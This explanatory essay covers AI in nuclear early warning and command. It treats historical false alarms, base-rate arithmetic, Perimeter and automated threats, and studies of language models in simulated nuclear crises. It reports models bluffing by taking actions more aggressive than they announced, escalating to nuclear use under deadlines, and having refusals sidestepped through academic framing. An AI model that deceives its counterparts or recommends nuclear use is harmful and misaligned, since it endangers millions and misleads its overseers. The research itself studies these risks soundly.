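On 5 October 1960, a new American radar in Greenland appeared to show a large Soviet missile attack. The radar had picked up echoes from the Moon rising over Norway. Its designers had not planned for echoes from so far away, and its computer treated them as signals from nearby objects. Officers at the North American air defence headquarters doubted the warning, partly because Moscow was unlikely to start a nuclear war while the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York for a United Nations meeting.

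On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several long-range missiles. Its satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, suspected a malfunction because a real first strike would probably have involved many more missiles and ground radars had detected nothing. Depp and Scharre write that he reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command. On either account, he did not tell his superiors that an attack was under way.

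In both cases people used information that the warning system did not. A modern AI system could take account of where a foreign leader is or how large a first strike would probably be, so these cases do not show that only people can recognise a false alarm. But its designers would have to foresee which facts might matter, and the designers of the 1960 system did not foresee that the Moon could cause a false alarm.

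Human doubt can also be wrong. Petrov's reasoning would have failed if the United States had started with a small strike, perhaps to destroy the Soviet leadership before a larger attack. People's fears can also bias a machine's results. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier preprint of *Delegating Destruction*, describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program for estimating the risk of an American first strike. Soviet officials gave it selected data that mostly supported their suspicions, and its biased results contributed to the war scare of 1983.

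### How often an alarm would be real

An alarm from an accurate system can still be more likely to be false than true, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, or about 0.4% a year. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

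(0.99 × 0.00001) / (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 9%.

Out of 10 million days, about 100 would bring an attack, and the system would detect 99 of those. It would also give about 1,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the 1,099 alarms would be real.

| Invented case | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|
| One system, with a false alarm on one day in 10,000 | 9% |
| One system, with a false alarm on one day in 100,000 | 50% |
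| The first system in a crisis, when the chance of attack that day is 1 in 1,000 | 91% |
| Two systems like the first one, which fail independently and both give an alarm | 99.9% |
| The same two systems, if a tenth of each one's false alarms affect both | 50% |

Better sensors and software could therefore help a lot. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, as in the second row, the chance that an alarm was real would rise from 9% to about 50%. Detecting more real attacks would raise that chance much less. If the first system caught 99.9% of attacks instead of 99%, an alarm would still have only a 9% chance of being real.

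But it would be very hard to prove that AI had reduced false alarms to that rate. To be 95% confident that they occur on fewer than one day in 100,000, engineers would have to run the system for about 820 years without a false alarm. They can replay old sensor data and simulate attacks, but a simulation includes only the problems its designers thought of.

Countries regularly test missiles and launch satellites, so an AI could learn what a launch looks like from plenty of real examples. But there has never been a war in which two nuclear powers used nuclear weapons against each other, so it would have to learn what an attack looks like from simulations or people's guesses. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* adds that an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would have to resist an enemy who fed it misleading data, and that engineers have found such systems very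 difficult to build.

### Trust, time and shared mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to trust a machine too much and stop using their own judgement. An officer who hears that a warning system is 99% accurate may think an alarm is 99% certain to be real, though the probability in the example is only 9%. Schwartz and Horowitz fear that the next person in Petrov's position might simply believe the computer.

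Putting a person in charge of the final step is not enough to prevent mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft even though people had to approve the shots. Depp and Scharre say the operators did not fully understand the highly automated system they were supposed to control. They also think it unrealistic to expect someone to watch a machine passively for hours and then suddenly notice its mistake and take over.

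Improving the system could make this problem worse. If false alarms occurred on only one day in 100,000, or about once every 270 years, most officers would never see one in their careers. They would have good reason to trust the system and little practice in doubting it. Realistic drills could help if some included convincing false alarms.

AI's effect on the time available is less clear. A president would have about ten minutes to decide, and faster analysis could leave a few more of them for deliberation. But if both sides use AI to plan and attack faster, they may lose those minutes again. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading cut the stock market's value by about a trillion dollars within minutes. The market recovered more easily than a bombed city could. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, Isabelle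 Williams questions whether people have meaningful control if events move so fast that they must rely on AI to keep up.

An enemy, or a third party hoping to start a war, could also use AI to deceive leaders. Shanahan gives the example of deepfakes, realistic audio or video fabricated by AI, in which a political or military leader seems to make a statement during a crisis. Suppose officials see a fake video of a rival president announcing an attack, and it raises their estimate of the chance of an attack that day from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the warning system then gives a false alarm, they will calculate that the alarm is 91% likely to be real, as in the third row of the table, even though nobody has tampered with the system.

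The usual protection against a false alarm is to require confirmation from a different kind of sensor. The United States checks a possible missile attack with two independent methods, such as satellites and ground radars. In the example, an attack reported by two independent alarms is 99.9% likely to be real, but requiring both alarms would miss about 2% of attacks instead of 1%. Depp and Scharre ask whether the United States should also require agreement between two AI systems built with different algorithms and trained on different data.

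This would be valuable only if the two systems made different mistakes. If a tenth of their false alarms had a common cause, an alarm from both would be only 50% likely to be real. Two companies might, for instance, train their software on the same old missile tests or buy a component from the same supplier. Shanahan also worries that an error could spread from one AI system to the next. A president might then see several reports that agreed but all rested on one mistake.

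Hackers could cause such errors deliberately. *Out of the Loop Again* describes war games in which Jacquelyn Schneider and her colleagues gave some teams a way to break into an opponent's nuclear command system. The players were officers, officials and academics from around the world. Many teams used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the teams that had it launched a nuclear attack. Players do not face real retaliation, but the result is a reason to worry about any AI tool that gives attackers a new way into these systems.

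### Uses that could add safety

Most writing on the subject emphasises these dangers. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), used a chatbot to search for recent publications on the topic. He found several hundred, and most of those from outside the US military seemed negative. The method is rough, but the impression is probably right.

Depp and Scharre argue that AI could also reduce nuclear risk if it improved early warning and made a country's second-strike forces harder to destroy, which would give its government less reason to fire early. They want machines to provide speed and precision while people supply context and judgement, and they think militaries should design and test people and machines as one system.

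This is a sensible standard because the present system also makes mistakes. An AI that only checked sensors for faults would be fairly safe, since its main effect would be to give officers another reason to doubt an alarm. It could still lead them to dismiss a real attack, but a country with a secure second-strike force could survive that mistake better than a mistaken launch. Schwartz and Horowitz note that AI's ability to process large amounts of data is less useful against an opponent with only a few weapons to watch.

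Agahi accepts many of these benefits but warns that faster analysis is dangerous if nobody checks the intelligence behind it. She cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people during a campaign in which the US military used AI to identify targets. Unlike the many quick decisions in an air campaign, a nuclear warning would get the attention of a country's most senior officials, but they would still have only minutes to check the AI's output.

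Depp and Scharre would rule out some uses. They oppose putting nuclear weapons on drones that can go on patrol and return, because the operators might lose contact with them. In 2017 a small US Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it. They also oppose any system with a standing order to launch.

### Perimeter and the case for automated retaliation

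Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliating after the loss of the country's leaders, dates from the 1980s. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership and waited for a set time. If no signal came, it passed launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker. The system was only partly automatic, because that officer still had to act. Russian officials called it "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that they had improved it.

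Such a system could make a leader less hasty, because a leader who was confident that retaliation would follow a real attack could wait to see whether any warheads landed. In the first row of the table, a leader who launched on an alarm would be wrong ten times out of eleven. The enemy would also gain less by trying to kill the leadership. But the Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so any benefit at the time came mostly from calming its own leaders.

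Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States might need an automated response based on AI because new weapons, such as hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles, leave less time to respond. Depp and Scharre reply that it would be safer to strengthen the forces that can survive a first strike. Their answer is convincing for the United States, whose submarines can survive an attack and respond afterwards. It is less useful for a country with a small arsenal and a single vulnerable command centre, which may be unable to afford submarines and may find automation tempting.

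The system could mistake another disaster for an attack by another state. If terrorists exploded a nuclear bomb in Moscow during a crisis in which Perimeter was active, the sensors would correctly detect a nuclear explosion, and the leaders might be dead or unable to communicate. The officer in the bunker would have to work out who was responsible with almost no information, and if the system were fully automatic, no one would have the chance to try.

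### Automated threats and coercion

Perimeter was meant for defence, but a country could also use automation to make threats. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) consider a scenario in which Russia invades a neighbour and threatens nuclear war if NATO intervenes. Such a threat is usually hard to believe because carrying it out could lead to Russia's own destruction. But a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to consider them. Automating the launch is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, so that the other driver has to swerve.

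To test whether this would work, Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed 117 British members of parliament (MPs) and two samples of the British public, of 800 and about 1,060 people. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, he keeps control of the launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if it detects such an attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

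Each member of the public read one of the two versions, assigned at random. Because there were so few MPs, each read both, in random order. In the first public survey, Schwartz and Horowitz told respondents that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They left this out of the other two surveys because a real system might allow someone to override the computer.

| Effect of automating the threat | First public sample | Second public sample | MPs |
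|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked | Up 12.3 percentage points | Up | No significant change, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for attacking despite the threat | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 percentage points |
| Estimated chance of a nuclear accident | Up more than 13 percentage points | Up | No significant change |

In the first sample, 20% of respondents strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the ordinary one. Automation did not significantly increase respondents' fear of Russia in general, their support for military spending or their opposition to nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz had expected all three to rise. They suggest that any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed these attitudes close to their limits.

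Explicit threats were also more credible than vague ones. In the first public survey in *Out of the Loop Again*, 35% of participants thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied a vague warning. That rose to 56% when Putin explicitly threatened to use one, and support for attacking the Russian forces fell from 54% to 45%. A leader could therefore gain some of the advantage of automation just by making an explicit threat.

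The results for MPs are the most relevant to government policy and the hardest to interpret. MPs became less willing to defy Putin, although on average they did not think he was more likely to carry out his threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought voters would more easily accept backing down. The survey did not establish which explanation was right. With only 117 participants and three outcomes, the single significant result could also be partly due to chance.

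Real leaders would seldom have the certainty that the survey gave its participants. A government can easily announce an automated system, but it is hard to prove that the software is on and that nobody has kept a secret way to stop it. If people believed there was a 50% chance that the system was real, the 12-point increase in the first sample might shrink to about six points. Schwartz and Horowitz think even an uncertain claim could make a threat more believable. They suggest a government might support its claim with a demonstration, public statements or private messages to its opponents.

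A government that really turned the system on would take a serious risk. If the system falsely detected an attack on one day in 10,000, a 100-day crisis would carry about a 1% chance of an accidental launch. In a war zone full of aircraft and missiles, false detections might be ten times as common, which would raise the chance to close to 10%. The other side might also automate its retaliation, and then one software error could start a nuclear exchange before anyone could stop it.

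Bluffing would avoid this risk as long as nobody discovered the bluff. But NATO's spies might learn that the system was off, so a leader whose invasion depended on the threat would have a reason to turn the system on.

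## What language models do in simulated nuclear crises

If officials ask language models, the systems behind chatbots, to draw up options in a crisis, the danger depends partly on which options the models tend to recommend. Researchers have tested this by having models lead imaginary countries in war games or advise real ones in invented crises.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments, both published in 2024, which suggested that models escalate easily. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran war games between invented nations. Most models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a game about the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. That game had no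 nuclear options. The models in both studies are now far out of date.

### A crisis between two models

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had 1,944 warheads and a small army, and the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

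On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from a list of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

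Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose an action at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would replace it with an action up to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Payne measured bluffing by comparing what each model announced with what it then did. When Claude took a mild action, its announcement had been accurate 84% of the time. When its action fell between nuclear posturing and limited nuclear use, it went further than it had announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and it sometimes went further than it had announced even when its actions were mild, so its opponents had little reason to believe it.

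### What the 95% figure counts

Payne uses the study's best-known figure, 95%, in two ways. In one passage it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. In another it is the share in which at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher step. Both equal 20 of the 21 games. The only game in which neither side went beyond signalling was GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns.

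The second figure slightly overstates how often anyone used a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher steps are only threats to destroy the enemy's cities. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, the true share would be 17 of 21 games, or 81%.

Both percentages count games, and a game contained about 31 moves on average. Out of about 650 moves, Payne found 28 at or above limited nuclear use before the final turn. Even if both sides' final moves were always at that level too, such moves would make up about 11% of the total. A small chance on each move is enough to make nuclear use likely at some point in a long game. For example, if each move independently had a 7% chance of nuclear use, about nine in ten 31-move games would include it.

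| Highest level a model reached, as a share of its games | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited nuclear use or higher | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat to destroy cities or higher | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row represents three attacks, only one of which a model chose deliberately. Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a game in which Payne had told both sides that whoever struck first would probably survive. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one game and several tactical strikes in another, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these attacks as GPT-5.2's choice, but the main text clearly describes them as accidents. The tactical strikes became all-out war only because the accident was the largest the rules allowed, though GPT-5.2 had already escalated far enough for an accident to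 have that result.

### Deadlines and concessions

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns, though many finished sooner. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached limited nuclear use in one game out of six and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Claude won six out of six games without a deadline and two out of six with one.

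In one of the deadline games, the players competed for mineral deposits that would all go to whoever held more territory after turn 15. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat", and won with a limited nuclear strike. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines might have concluded that it was safely cautious. But the games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, including one in which defeat meant the destruction of the government. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

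No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions. Only 27% of 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that" led the other side to de-escalate on the next turn.

Payne suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in, or that they think any concession would ruin their reputation. The game's rules offer a simpler explanation. A side that conceded while its opponent pressed on would lose territory, and Payne had warned the models in several scenarios that backing down would lose them allies or encourage new challengers. A side could also gain territory just by making a threat. In one game, Claude was close to victory on the eleventh of twelve turns when GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy its cities.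 The scoring immediately gave GPT-5.2 enough territory to win, although Claude had conceded nothing.

### Advice on a single decision

A model that advises a government would usually answer particular questions rather than run a whole war. Jensen and colleagues, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, tested this advisory use more directly. Two international relations specialists wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis and the rest about arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to prevent it. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of a country's nuclear arsenal. The researchers varied the countries and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then put each one to eight models five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

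In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, from another Chinese developer. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

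These results are closer to Payne's than they appear from the headline figures. Between 4% and 11% of the moves in his games were at or above limited nuclear use, a category that included some threats. The remaining difference may come from the different models, the pressure of a continuing contest, or the lack of any reward for winning in Jensen and colleagues' study.

These results don't support classing the models as hawks or doves. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation more often than any other model, in 58% of its answers, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. In the arms-control scenarios, it advised against cooperating 69% of the time. All eight models almost always advised countries without nuclear weapons not to build them.

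The models also often gave different answers to the same prompt. A model's five answers to an escalation prompt were all identical only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for the Chinese model DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. For 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. A model could therefore recommend a nuclear threat to one official and a non-nuclear option to a colleague who asked the same question.

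Part of this variation comes from a setting that makes a model's answers more random. An organisation could turn it down, but that would only make the answers more consistent. Gemini gave the most consistent advice on escalation and was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use.

### How the country, the wording and the language matter

The models' advice depended heavily on which country asked for it. In otherwise identical situations, an average of 31% of the eight models' recommendations were nuclear for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different strategies. Pakistan, for instance, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Still, officials who asked a model to play North Korea in a war game might mistake the model's assumptions for evidence about North Korean leaders.

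Changing the wording usually mattered less. In some prompts, the researchers added that the country's survival might be at stake and that some people favoured a strategic nuclear strike. This raised the share of nuclear recommendations from 16% to 24% for DeepSeek and by about four percentage points each for GLM and GPT-5.2. The share did not change significantly for the other five models.

The language of the question can make a much larger difference. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional country, Alpha, in the last round of a contest with its rival, Beta. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons. If it launches them, it destroys Beta and wins at once, and no retaliation is possible. Touchent ran each version of the question 30 times. The table gives the share of runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch.

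| Alpha's position before the last round | Question in English | Question in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a similar effect when Alpha was winning easily, launching in 53% of runs in English and 13% in Japanese. It launched in every run in French and Portuguese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language, so asking in Japanese makes a difference only with some models.

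To find the cause, Touchent asked Claude the question in English but told it to reason in Japanese. When Alpha was winning easily, Claude launched in 37% of runs, compared with 93% when he told it to reason in English. The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the question. The instruction to reason in English also had an effect of its own, since Claude launched in only 40% of runs without it. An official might add a similar instruction without realizing that it could change the advice.

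Touchent suggests that Japanese texts connect nuclear weapons with their victims more closely than English ones do. In Japanese, Claude often mentioned the moral consequences of a launch or the deaths of millions, although the prompt mentioned neither. The explanation is plausible but unproven, and only one of 8,646 pieces of reasoning included the Japanese name for Hiroshima. Small differences in translation could also have contributed, because another Claude model translated the prompts, but they could not explain why Claude answered the same English question so differently when it reasoned in Japanese.

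### What the simulations leave out

The main reason to doubt that these results apply to a real nuclear crisis is that the games reward winning and impose little penalty for nuclear war. Payne's game counted the outcome as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn. A side that attacked alone could win, because the game might end before its opponent could retaliate, and the threat of retaliation is what deters real nuclear powers. In Touchent's game, the victim had nothing to retaliate with, and he told the models that their leaders expected them to win. A model that launches is following its instructions, so the result is some evidence about its moral restraint but not about deterrence between nuclear powers.

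Jensen and colleagues avoided this problem by not keeping score, but four of the five options they offered were ways to escalate. In a small follow-up test they added "None of the above", and models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed were close to one of the original options, often with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A real adviser could also recommend asking for more information or speaking privately to the enemy.

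The models may also behave differently because the crisis is fictional. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. His launch rates therefore describe what models do after someone gets around their refusals. Refusals seem easy to get around, since Jensen and colleagues simply told the models they were advisers on nuclear decisions and received six refusals in about 380,000 answers.

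None of the three recent studies put the same questions to people, so we cannot tell whether human advisers would have been more cautious than the models. People also launch nuclear attacks in war games, as some teams did in Schneider's. Real leaders have not done so since 1945, but Payne points out that 80 years is a short record and that some crises may have ended peacefully by luck. He also suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that a model can describe such fear without feeling it.

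No nuclear state says it lets a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that people will keep control of that decision. These statements do not rule out having a model write the summary or the list of options that a leader reads before deciding.

### From bad advice to war

The studies are good evidence that a model's advice can change for reasons that have little to do with the crisis. An organisation that wanted to use a model would have to test the exact system it planned to install many times, with and without deadlines, and in every language its staff used. The results would apply only until the developer updated the model.

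It is much harder to say how far such advice would raise the probability of war. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year there is a 5% chance of a crisis in which leaders consult a model, a 2% chance that it then recommends nuclear use, and a 5% chance that they follow that advice. The yearly chance of nuclear use by this route would be 0.005%. The studies help estimate only the chance that a model recommends nuclear use, and they do so under artificial conditions.

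Advice to make a threat may be more dangerous, because models give it more often and leaders are more likely to take it. If a model recommended a nuclear threat in 15% of such crises and leaders agreed half the time, the chance of such a threat would be almost 0.4% each year. Most threats would not lead to war, and human advisers would have recommended some of them anyway. We would need to compare the model's advice with theirs in the same crises to know how much danger it added.

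## How the either/or framing shapes policy

Governments have to set policy without knowing how much danger AI adds, so their decisions depend heavily on how people describe the choice to them. Some describe AI as a threat on the scale of nuclear war, and others as a race, a weapon that a country may need within minutes, or a machine that must never launch a nuclear weapon. Some effects of these descriptions on policy are documented, while others are only plausible.

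### AI as a danger like nuclear war

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories did not say that any of these dangers deserved less attention, or that reducing one would increase another. But people who compare AI to nuclear war are likely to look to nuclear institutions for a remedy.

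*AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) describes two proposals of this kind. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an agency modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees American reactors. The comparison has influenced what people propose. It is harder to show that the statement itself changed any law, and the statement may have reflected an analogy that was already popular.

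Klyman and Piliero accept part of the analogy. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced model requires specialised chips, so governments can restrict who builds either. But a reactor can produce electricity without making bomb-grade material, which gives inspectors a specific activity to look for. There is no comparable distinction between a model that helps chemists design medicines and one that helps terrorists make a neurotoxin. Centrifuges are also fairly easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas anyone can copy a published model and cheaply remove its safeguards. Finally, companies do most AI development, building 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

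Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what states do with AI than try to contain the technology. A Cold War agreement on incidents at sea required the American and Soviet navies to give notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and governments could do the same for AI accidents or large training runs. The Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space, offers another model. Such rules are probably easier to agree on than a ban, but they work best against deliberate acts, such as using AI for propaganda, because a government can't promise that a misaligned system will obey. Someone whose main fear is losing control of AI would therefore still want limits on who may train the most powerful models.

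*Today's AI Threat*, a commentary in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, disputes the comparison of AI to a sudden nuclear attack. It argues that AI is more like a nuclear winter because it disrupts global systems through uncertain chains of events, and gives the examples of disinformation, political polarisation and fake media. It warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

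This comparison would lead governments to spend more on preventing gradual harms and less on preparing for one decisive disaster. But a nuclear winter would follow from a decision someone made in minutes, and the surest way to prevent it is to prevent the war. Gradual harms can also make a sudden disaster more likely. For example, leaders who have stopped trusting public information may be quicker to believe a false report of an attack.

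### AI as a race

People who think the leader in AI will dominate the world see any delay as dangerous. Rendall and colleagues show how far official language has adopted this idea. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Trump has declared that whoever wins AI wins, and his administration has promised to dismantle regulations it considers unnecessary obstacles to winning.

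Officials also use the race to justify particular measures. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Four days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

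The race is a documented reason for these policies, though it may not be the decisive one. An administration that disliked regulation might have opposed it even without a rival. The race also does not override everything else, since Washington still lets China buy Nvidia's H200, a fairly advanced chip.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge has long criticised talk of an AI race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), he and the philosopher Stephen Cave argued that such rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing yet. It could create a climate of fear that discourages careful discussion, and help to start a real race in which developers would have reasons to neglect safety. Companies may gain from this rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical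 rivals", a policy that would benefit his own company.

The United States and China are still rivals in AI. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, McGuire says that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says that China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. These are good reasons to monitor Chinese AI, protect American models from theft and avoid halting development alone, but they do not show that every delay is dangerous. If both countries slowed down together, neither would lose its position, and even a large lead might not let one country dominate a rival with a secure second-strike capability.

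Race rhetoric has not prevented every agreement. Bessent said that an understanding with China on military AI had nothing to do with competition. But Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two governments therefore seem able to discuss accidents and human control, but not to agree on limits to AI development. The race framing is a plausible cause, though mutual distrust might have had the same effect without it.

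### The missile attack as a test case

In early 2026, a hypothetical missile attack became part of a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The company allowed military use of its Claude models but ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes".

In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, Albergotti (2026) reported for Semafor that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's ban on autonomous weapons would lead it to refuse to let Claude help stop a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States. According to people familiar with the administration, Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

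A Washington Post report, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), gives a defence official's similar account, though some details differ. Semafor dated the exchange to early December, while the Post placed it in January and described an intercontinental ballistic missile. Anthropic called the account of Amodei's answer "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Two established outlets therefore confirm that officials used the example, but Amodei's answer remains in dispute.

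Officials cited the exchange as a flashpoint in the dispute. In February they gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its restrictions, and threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act and to exclude it from defence work. But the missile example probably didn't cause the conflict. *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* (Constantin, 2026) describes emails, later released in court, in which the two sides argued over whether an AI company could restrict military use at all. Open Magazine's *The Claude War* reports that a federal judge later ruled for Anthropic and called the government's treatment of the company retaliation.

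The example makes any restriction look as if it could lead to the destruction of a city. Asking a company for permission while missiles were in the air would be absurd, and a commander has good reason to want certainty about a supplier beforehand. But the two sides were negotiating in peacetime and could have written an exception for missile defence into the contract without requiring Anthropic to let software choose human targets. Imagining an emergency is a good way to test whether a rule would fail in a crisis, but one rule's failure is a poor reason to remove every other restriction.

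It is also unclear who should write such rules. Michael argued that the government, not companies, should have the final say. Albergotti cites an argument in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that Congress should decide the matter rather than leave it to bargaining between a defence secretary and a chief executive.

### Promises about who may launch

During the dispute, the Pentagon said it was not considering any policy that would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The United States has promised human control over that decision since the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's main statement of nuclear policy. In ChinaTalk, McGuire recalls suggesting such a promise at the White House in mid-2021, when defence officials could not see why anyone would delegate the decision to a machine.

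On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (quoted in Saltini and Pan, 2024, *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*). Vaddi, then a White House official, regards it as a success that the same sentence appeared in both governments' accounts of the meeting, though he does not call the statement an agreement.

The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the promises of seven nuclear states. The translation from Russian is unofficial.

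| State | What it has said |
|---|---|
| United States (2026) | It will keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |
| Britain, France and the United States (2022) | They will keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| China (2025) | "All relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, and people must take ultimate responsibility |
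| Russia (2026) | "Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons |
| India (2026) | "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| Pakistan (undated) | It supports "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions" |

The Western promises are broader than the joint American and Chinese statement because the word "informing", read literally, covers warnings and advice as well as the launch decision. Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because international law does not define it, but Pakistan uses that phrase. These promises would therefore be difficult to combine in a single treaty.

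In section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The clause covers how people carry out a decision but not the information behind it.

International meetings have produced more statements than rules. Russia and Pakistan set out their positions in response to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239 on military uses of AI. The United States, Russia and France repeated or recalled their commitments in national reports for the 2026 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But according to the Arms Control Association, in July 2026 the major nuclear powers had not agreed on definitions and were not actively discussing how to put the principle into practice.

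### What the promises leave out

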